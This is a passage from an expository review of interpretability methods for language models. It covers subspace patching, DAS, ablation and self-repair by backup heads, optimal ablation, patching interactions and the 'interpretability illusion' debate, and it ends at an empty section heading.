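They tested several ways of choosing which part to replace. On entities that the methods had not seen in training, replacing the whole state scored 40.5%. DAS, which trains the subspace to be patched, scored 56.5%, and a version that also trains it to preserve the other attributes scored 60.1%. Each figure is the ordinary average of two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 50% on prompts the model answers correctly, whereas the harmonic mean would give it zero. Against that 50% baseline, 60.1% is a modest result, and four of the eight methods scored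 below the baseline.

None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. This suggests that the model may represent these attributes together, which would limit how selective any edit could be. *MIB* (2025) ran the test on a newer model, Gemma-2 2B. Replacing the whole state again failed to isolate the target attribute, while DAS did well in the middle layers.

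### Newer language models

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies Canby and colleagues' measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It also adds a new method for switching number, HDMI, which needs no probe. HDMI changes the final hidden state to raise the score of the desired verb form, such as "are", and lower the score of the original form, "is". Each cell in the table gives completeness, intervention selectivity and reliability on the Wikipedia agreement task.

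| Edit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |

AlterRep was again more reliable than FGSM on Llama, but less reliable on Pythia. PGD scored 0.47 on Llama, and the paper gives conflicting figures for it on Pythia. These scores are not directly comparable with those for BERT, because the bystander probe for Llama and Pythia has a third option for sentences without a bystander noun.

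HDMI changes the state in exactly the direction that favours the other verb form, so a large enough edit will change the verb whatever information the model normally uses. Its high scores therefore don't make it a good test of whether a model uses the subject's number. Its completeness is more informative, because the validation probe gave the subject's new number an average probability of 0.94 even though the edit targeted only the verb choice. This supports the concern that final-layer probes for the subject's number partly detect the verb the model is about to produce.

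Some of the paper's perfect selectivity scores are probably weak evidence that the edits were selective. On a gender agreement task, every edit scored 1.0000 on both models. The bystander was the type of preposition in the prompt, but prompts such as "John walked because" have no preposition, so the probe was unlikely to detect damage. Khorasani and colleagues did not test any erasers, so their results cannot show whether switching is also more reliable than erasure in these models.

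Validation probes are also limited because an edit can change a probe's output without affecting the model much. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examine this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judges statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They rank the features by how closely each aligns with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it.

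Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it for 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%. The shared features' larger effect on answers is unsurprising, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. But the probe-only features shifted the reading much more while changing fewer answers, so a large change in a validation probe's reading is weak evidence that an edit changed something the model uses.

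## Switching off attention heads that others replace

An ablation can mislead even if it removes only its target. Later components compute their outputs from the edited state, and if they contribute more than usual, the final output hardly changes. The researcher may then conclude that the component she removed does very little.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a case of this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. This task, indirect object identification, has since become a standard test for methods that look for important components, and researchers have also used it to study subspace patching.

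A logit is the score a model gives a word before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues traced the answer to three heads in the later layers, which they call name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. In a separate test of copying, each head put the input name among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

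They then removed all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. No name is repeated in those sentences, so the average holds no information about which name to leave out. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4.

After the removal, other heads added the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject. The 5% drop therefore greatly understates how much the name movers contribute when they are intact.

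They guessed that the cause was dropout, since disabling random units throughout training would favor models with backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and they write that this disproves the guess. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but it may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

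### What a component adds and what its removal costs

The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to a word's logit, with every other component held at its value from the unedited run. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can compute this simply by taking the dot product of the component's output with the model's stored vector for the word and dividing by the scale of the final state. The total effect is the change in the logit when she replaces the component's output and lets all later layers recompute theirs.

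Suppose a head contributes 2 units to a logit difference of 5. When a researcher removes it, a later head that had contributed nothing adds 1.5, so the logit difference falls only to 4.5. The drop of 0.5 correctly measures the net effect of removing the head, but it understates the 2 units the head contributes on ordinary inputs.

McGrath and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of every layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it.

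In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 grew substantially, while the other attention layers barely changed. The later feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, normally reduce the logit of the word the model ranks first, an effect the researchers call erasure. They reduced it less once layer 18, which had raised it, was gone. This drop in erasure looks like a backup in the final score, even though nothing has replaced the missing component.

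When layers in the middle of the network were ablated, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation there would show only about 30% of the layer's contribution. The direct effect of layer 23 (of 32) accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers responded, and almost all of that response consisted of later layers erasing less.

Measuring direct effects cannot simply replace ablation, though. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying information to later layers.

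Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example above, this is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much from one token to the next that no single correction would recover a head's direct effect from its ablation score. For some heads, the direct effect and the ablation score showed no clear relationship. On some tokens, ablating a head that had supported the correct word raised that word's logit.

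They argue that this is less of a problem for finding a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so most of them would still stand out if ablation understated their effects. Components near the cut-off could be wrongly included or left out.

### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than from another component. Before a transformer converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a number proportional to the state's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the state, removing it makes the state shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of everything that remains on the logits.

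For a head with nothing but this step after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 2, and S is 5% larger than S′. The logit changes by 0.05 × 10 − 1.05 × 2 = −1.6. The self-repair is 0.4, even though no other component's output has changed.

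In Pythia-160M, the attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation step follows a head in the last layer. Any self-repair after such a head is removed must therefore come from rescaling. Replacing the output of one of these heads with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been raising it too. Rushing and Nanda studied another head in the same layer on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its mean output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on other text.

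It is unclear how much of self-repair this rescaling explains. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of about 30%, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The figure also depends on limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which they did because the raw percentages were too extreme to interpret. They call it a directional measure. It is safe to conclude that rescaling contributes noticeably, and a researcher can separate it from other kinds of repair by holding the scale fixed during the ablation.

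Much of the rest comes from a few feed-forward neurons that perform erasure. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But these neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. So a researcher can't solve the problem by finding a head's backup once and removing both.

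It is odd that a network compensates for damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines a prediction of the next word, so several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it only if an earlier one has not. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 the states that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads copied names too. These heads also copy names in other kinds of text without any ablation. On this view, they are ordinary heads that are not needed for these sentences. The hypothesis does not explain why heads that detect earlier repetitions of a word don't seem to have backups. Some self-repair may also be a side effect of giving later layers an off-distribution state.

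### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing a component's output with zeros, an average or its value from another input can lead to very different conclusions about that component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute this to two effects that every replacement combines: deletion, the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, the harm done by whatever the replacement adds. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output from a sentence about Anna deletes the support for "Mary" but also inserts support for "Anna".

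To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They find it by starting from the mean output and adjusting it with gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss, because the average loss from random replacements is an average of the losses from individual constants, and so can't be lower than the smallest of them.

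They compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, measuring how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from its original ones. For the median component, the first column of numbers shows the damage from the optimal constant as a percentage of each method's damage. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual patching, which uses the same sentence with different names.

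| Replacement | Optimal damage as share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value from the counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation therefore shows nine times as much damage as replacement with the optimal constant, and mean ablation shows three times as much. The ranking of the components also changes, most of all with zeros.

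The choice of replacement also affects how good a whole circuit looks. The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand looks close to the best possible when everything outside it is replaced with optimal constants, but poor with the other replacements. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had 29% less loss. With the other replacements, automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss.

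Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage from other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the particular input than those methods' replacements do. But the lowest damage isn't necessarily the best measure of what a component does. If one constant triggers the backup heads and another does not, the procedure will select the first, and the component will look less important.

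The constant can also preserve information that is the same throughout the task. Every sentence in this task repeats a name, so a head that only signalled that a name was repeated would have a constant output, and replacing it with that constant would have no effect. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their averages from sentences with three different names. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component's input-specific information, which is useful for finding a small sufficient circuit, but it cannot show how much the component contributed in the original run.

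### One patch, two quantities

Activation patching uses values from real inputs, but its results still depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse this by comparing two ways of patching. Most studies run the model on the original (clean) prompt and patch in a component's value from a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Researchers can also run the corrupted prompt and patch in the clean value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first method shows which patches break the behaviour and the second shows which restore it.

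The invented head from earlier illustrates the difference. Each cell gives the logit difference for one combination.

| | Rest of the network on clean prompt | Rest of the network on corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head's clean value | 5 | 2 |
| Head's corrupted value | 4.5 | 0 |

The standard estimate is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Patching the other way gives 2 − 0 = 2, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat as the head's own effect. The gap between the two estimates is the interaction:

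5 − 2 − 4.5 + 0 = −1.5

The standard estimate is always the component's own effect plus this interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Here the interaction is negative because the later head compensates only when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt.

One of the actual name movers, head 9 in layer 9, has almost the same pattern. Its own effect was 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, but an interaction of −2.281 reduced the standard estimate to 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth.

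The interaction grows with the distance between the two runs. If the later layers respond linearly, a change in the head has the same effect whatever the rest of the network is doing, so there is no interaction. Otherwise, when the output varies smoothly, the interaction is

δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, and H is the average curvature of the output. In the simplest curved case, the output is the product of two numbers, m and b. If both rise from 0 to 1, the interaction is 1 × 1 = 1. If both rise only to 0.1, it is 0.01.

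The experiments support this. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two ways of patching ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 when the names were unrelated.

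However, closer prompts are not always better. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and the standard estimate ranks four heads that help detect the repetition outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second.

Reporting only a component's own effect would instead miss most of the heads that help detect repetition or pass on its position, because that effect is measured in the corrupted run, where no name is repeated. Nine such heads ranked in the top 26 by the standard estimate, but only one did by its own effect. The name "own effect" is slightly misleading, because this effect too depends on the context in which the researcher measures it.

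Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. If the interaction is near zero, the researcher can trust that the component's effect does not depend on which prompt the rest of the network is processing. A large negative value suggests that something compensates for the component. A large positive value with almost no effect in the corrupted run suggests that the component matters only when others are active.

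These signs do not show which components are involved. All four backup heads that resemble name movers had negative interactions, which suggests that they might matter more once the name movers are removed. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of the four had about the same effect as before. Wang and colleagues had chosen their backup heads by the size of each head's effect after the removal, so a head could qualify even if its effect had not changed.

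Some other heads did respond. The effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of another rose from −0.36 to 0.24. A head that normally lowers the score of the correct name changed even more, from −1.25 to 0.27. This weaker suppression resembles the reduced erasure in *The Hydra Effect*, and it means the backup heads are only part of the reason the model still succeeds.

### When either component is enough

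Compensation is one example of a general problem with tests that remove a single cause. Mueller traces these tests to the philosopher David Lewis, who said that an event E depends on a cause C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. If two components are each enough to produce an answer, removing either one leaves the other to produce it, so by Lewis's definition the answer depends on neither.

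Suppose a network answers "Mary" if either head A or head B copies the name, and both do. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would discard both, although removing them together would destroy the answer. Patching A's clean value into a corrupted run would reveal A's role, because A alone restores the answer. If the network needed both heads, removing either would destroy the answer, but patching either alone would not restore it. Running both tests therefore catches cases that one would miss.

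If removing head A leaves the output unchanged, there are two possible explanations. Head B may have been copying the name all along, which would mean the network uses both heads on ordinary inputs. Or B may have started copying it only when A was removed, which would mean the network uses only A on ordinary inputs. Measuring B's direct effect in the unedited run can distinguish the two.

A researcher can also check whether an ablation changes later components, even if the output stays the same. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a backup head's activity can depend on whether a name mover is present, and the answer can depend on the backup head, even though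 removing the name mover leaves the answer unchanged. Mueller recommends including at least some of these local dependencies when explaining how a network will generalise.

Finding redundant components by removing groups of them quickly becomes impractical because there are so many groups to test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues proposed removing the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the two. If the circuit contains every component the model uses, they should perform about equally well. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets one component at a time, they found some for which the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit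 was evidently missing something, but it was not obvious what, because most of these sets mixed heads from several classes.

Removing more heads does not guarantee a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched.

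## A patched direction that works through an unused route

While ablation can make an important component look unimportant, patching a single direction can make a layer that contributes almost nothing to a task appear to carry the information the task depends on. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a direction with this effect in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task on which Wang and colleagues had discovered the backup heads.

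### Learning which direction to patch

If h is the state to edit and s is the state from another input, one can write the earlier formula for a subspace patch along a direction u as

h + (s·u − h·u)u

To patch several perpendicular directions at once, the researcher makes them the columns of a matrix V and replaces h with h + VVᵀ(s − h).

The researcher still has to find the right direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to do this. One of its examples is a small network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. The network outputs "true" if the two entries of its hidden state add up to more than 1.8. The state is (−0.34, 0.94) when only q is true and (0.60, 1.28) when both are true.

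Suppose the researcher wants to change p from false to true in the state (−0.34, 0.94). Copying the first entry from the other state gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". Patching along u = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true". The network represents p separately from q, along a direction that combines both entries.

DAS starts from a hypothesis written as a simple algorithm with named variables, such as p. For each pair of inputs, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output if p took its value from one input and everything else came from the other. DAS then rotates both hidden states, copies the first k entries of one rotated state into the other, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, leaving the network's weights fixed, to bring the network's outputs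 as close as possible to the algorithm's.

The researcher normally chooses k in advance, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns it. The entries DAS does not copy can hold other variables or, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If this happens for 140 of 200 patches, the accuracy is 70%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that an accuracy of 100% for every variable means that interventions on the network and on the algorithm have the same effects.

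Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with a network that receives four items and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. DAS found separate subspaces for the two comparisons. They also reached 100% on a task about whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but there they could break the subspace down into representations of the two words. The subspace held the identities of the words rather than the relation between them, so perfect accuracy was not enough to establish what it represented.

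### Three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues use a network that copies its input to explain how a patch can mislead. For an input x, the network's three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input, but its weight is 0, so it can't affect the output, and they call it causally disconnected. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

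Suppose a researcher patches from input −1 into input 1 along the sum of the first two units, u = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The state for input 1 is (1, 0, 1), with a reading of 0.71, and the state for input −1 is (−1, 0, −1), with a reading of −0.71. The patch therefore has to lower the reading by 1.41:

(1, 0, 1) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, as if the input had been −1. But the third unit, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The readings differed only because of the disconnected unit. The patch spread that difference over both units, which pushed the dormant one to a value that no input produces.

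| What the patch copies from input −1 | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, separately | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Reading along their sum | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

Copying each unit's value has no effect, even though this also copies the value along the direction of their sum. Patching a whole subspace can therefore have less effect than patching one direction within it.

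The exact match with the third unit depends on the weight of 2. With a weight of 1, the patched output would be 0, halfway between the two inputs. But DAS searches for directions that change the output in the intended way, so it will still favour such a combination if nothing better is available. Makelov and colleagues also show that the most effective mixture has equal disconnected and dormant parts. If u makes an angle α with the disconnected direction and the rest of u lies along the dormant direction, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs, which is largest at 45 degrees.

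### The feed-forward layer in the middle

In the sentence "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name, John, comes second in the opening list, but in other sentences the repeated name comes first. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 whose output mainly indicates this position. The name movers in layers 9 and 10 use that output to attend to the other name.

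Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position, both at the last token: one in the residual stream after layer 8 and one among the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer lies between the heads that write the position and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

DAS was trained on several hundred sentence pairs to raise the logit of the name that would be correct with the other sentence's position, relative to the logit of the other name. The test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template.

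In the tests, the two sentences differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make GPT-2 prefer "John" to "Mary". The main measure was

1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

0% means no effect, 100% means the model gives both names equal probability, and anything higher means it gives the wrong name a higher probability. The table gives the average of this measure, followed by the interchange accuracy.

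| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
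| Only the part they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned direction in the feed-forward layer removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, while replacing every hidden unit in the layer slightly strengthened that preference. The three-unit network shows the same pattern, since copying both units has no effect but copying their sum does.

The split into two parts is the researchers' main diagnostic. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix W turns their values into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Since 3,072 dimensions cannot all fit into 768, W must send at least 2,304 of them to zero. They form its null space, and changes within it never leave the layer. The directions at right angles to the null space form the row space. Any direction u is the sum of a part in each:

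u = u_null + u_row, with W u_null = 0

The researcher then patches along each part separately. If the layer normally carries the information, the row-space part should work about as well as the whole direction. If the patch depends on a hidden pathway, the row-space part should do little, because activations on ordinary inputs hardly differ along it.

This applies to the three-unit network if we treat the first two units as the feed-forward layer and the third as the residual stream, which bypasses it. The first unit then spans the null space and the second spans the row space. Patching along either direction alone leaves the output at 1, but patching along their sum changes it to −1.

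In GPT-2, removing the null-space part cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The row-space part was therefore not completely dormant, but alone it produced less than a third of the effect. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. Makelov and colleagues also measured the layer's output to the residual stream along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This output barely depended on name position before the patch but depended on it strongly afterwards.

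A larger subspace did not solve the problem. Patching 100 directions in the feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference by 62%. When the researchers split each direction into its two parts and patched all 200 parts as one subspace, the logit difference fell by only 17%. In the residual stream, the split barely changed the result, and the logit difference fell by 190% before it and 200% after it.

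The random-weight control gives the strongest evidence that the layer's own computation did not produce the patch's effect. Makelov and colleagues built a feed-forward layer with random weights, scaled to give outputs about as large as the original's. They trained DAS on its hidden units and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real layer. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random layer had no learned role in choosing names, so a patch can succeed there just because the layer receives the position from earlier heads and can write to the directions that later heads read.

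### A direction that passed

The learned direction in the residual stream gave different results. Removing the part that the name movers ignore reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and copying the whole state also worked. (The learned direction outperformed the whole state, which may be a result of how DAS trains it.)

Makelov and colleagues compared this direction with one they derived without DAS. To derive it, they calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the derived direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. They also measured how much each earlier component wrote along the learned direction, and only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different amounts for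 the two name orders.

Another advantage of the residual stream is that earlier components can affect later computation at a token position only through it. No signal at that position can bypass the patch, whereas it could bypass one inside a feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks and checking the direction in other ways too.

These checks relied on knowing which heads mattered. The later heads together read every direction in the residual stream, so they share no null space in the strict sense. Makelov and colleagues instead used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers read to compute their attention patterns. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which heads to use.

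### From patches to factual edits

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For example, they might patch from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". They trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, covering eight kinds of relation. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the row-space part of each direction or replaced all the hidden units in the layer.

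They also show that each of these patches is equivalent to a permanent edit. A rank-one edit changes the layer's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input with hidden units h, the edit adds (b·h)a to the layer's output. The patch adds (s·u − h·u)Wu, so the two are equal for that input if

a = (s·u − h·u)Wu and b·h = 1

In the three-unit network, the first two units form a layer with output weights (0, 2). The patch from −1 into 1 changes this layer's output by −2, so a = −2, and one can choose b = (1, 0). The new weights are (−2, 2). For input 1, the layer now outputs −2 and the third unit adds 1, so the network outputs −1, as it did with the patch. The edit connects the first unit, which was disconnected, to the output. Because the edit is permanent, the network now outputs −x for every input x.

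With thousands of hidden units, many choices of b are possible, so one can pick the vector that disturbs other inputs least. Meng and colleagues (2022) choose b this way in ROME, their well-known method for rewriting facts. Makelov and colleagues replaced their patches with the corresponding edits and found nearly the same effects on the model's answers, even though an edit acts at every token and a patch at only one.

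The connection also holds approximately in reverse. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention on a single direction could closely match ROME's edits, although the direction's vector no longer had length 1. Without the null-space part, that intervention raised the probability of the new answer by less than 0.1% of the possible increase. An edit can therefore insert a fact without overwriting one stored in the layer, by making the layer's output depend on information about the subject that previously had no effect through its output weights.

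This may explain a puzzling result in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). They tested whether ROME works best where a fact appears to be stored, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's word vectors until the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the original activations in five neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

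In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, this measure of storage had a correlation of −0.13 with edit success, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the storage measure raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship for a variant of the editing task that closely resembled their localisation method, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

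The weak correlations may partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in layer 6, and more than 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for any measure to predict. But this doesn't support the assumption that Hase and colleagues were testing, because if editing works in almost every layer, a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

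Hidden pathways would explain the earlier result, because an edit can work at any feed-forward layer that receives information about the subject and can write the new answer to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL, not GPT-J, so they showed only that the mechanism could have produced that result. Using a hidden pathway is not a defect in an edit meant to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the original fact.

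### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these patches change the output but reject the word "illusion". They argue that null-space parts are normal in distributed representations. Earlier weights determine how hidden states vary between inputs, and this variation can include directions that later weights ignore. So even a direction that faithfully tracks a concept will usually have a null-space part.

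This is correct, but the diagnostic measures how much of the effect remains without such a part, and does not reject a direction just for having one. Wu and colleagues reply that a faithful direction can fail this test too, and show this with the three-unit network. When all three units are treated as one layer, the later weights use only the component along (0, 2, 1). The row-space part of the third unit is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the whole third unit from input 5 into input 1 gives 5, while patching only its row-space part gives 1.8. By this measure, the one unit that really carries the signal loses 80% of its effect.

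Their calculation leaves the row-space part at its reduced length, about 0.45. The vector's length enters the patching formula twice, in the reading and in the added change, so the effect falls to 0.45², or 20%. The same calculation for the sum of the first two units gives 2.6, which preserves 40% of the effect and makes the misleading direction look better than the faithful one. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, both directions give 5. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion in this example, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the illusion larger.

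The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so that test does not support the diagnostic in this network either. The network has only one output, so patching along the single direction that affects it always reproduces the other input's output. In GPT-2, the row space has 768 dimensions and a direction can fail the test. The objection does show that the answer depends on which units are counted as part of the layer, since the diagnostic worked when the third unit was outside it.

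Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Their replication gave almost the same figures as the original, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find relevant structure. They say their own studies routinely find much higher values, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. On this reading, DAS did not give a false result, because a researcher would have rejected a direction with such low accuracy.

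They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage while the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, it falls by about 50% if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't apply to this experiment, where the average logit difference was about 3.3, making the correct name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one. A 46.7% fall would reduce this to about six times.

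Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component alone should not be expected to reverse the answer, because four heads write the position and three main ones read it. The replication by Wu and colleagues supports this. When they trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Combining the two heads that mattered most gave less than 20%, and using the combined output of all the heads gave about 48%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the heads rather than absent. Low accuracy from patching a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component carries none of the information.

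Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this without generalising to other facts. They say DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who include Geiger, say that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small data set.

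Overfitting cannot explain the name position result, because the test sentences were new. Using a single pair is also reasonable for the comparison with ROME, which inserts one fact at a time. But the factual experiments are poor evidence about how often DAS would mislead someone who trained and tested it properly.

### Do directions that cancel count as used?

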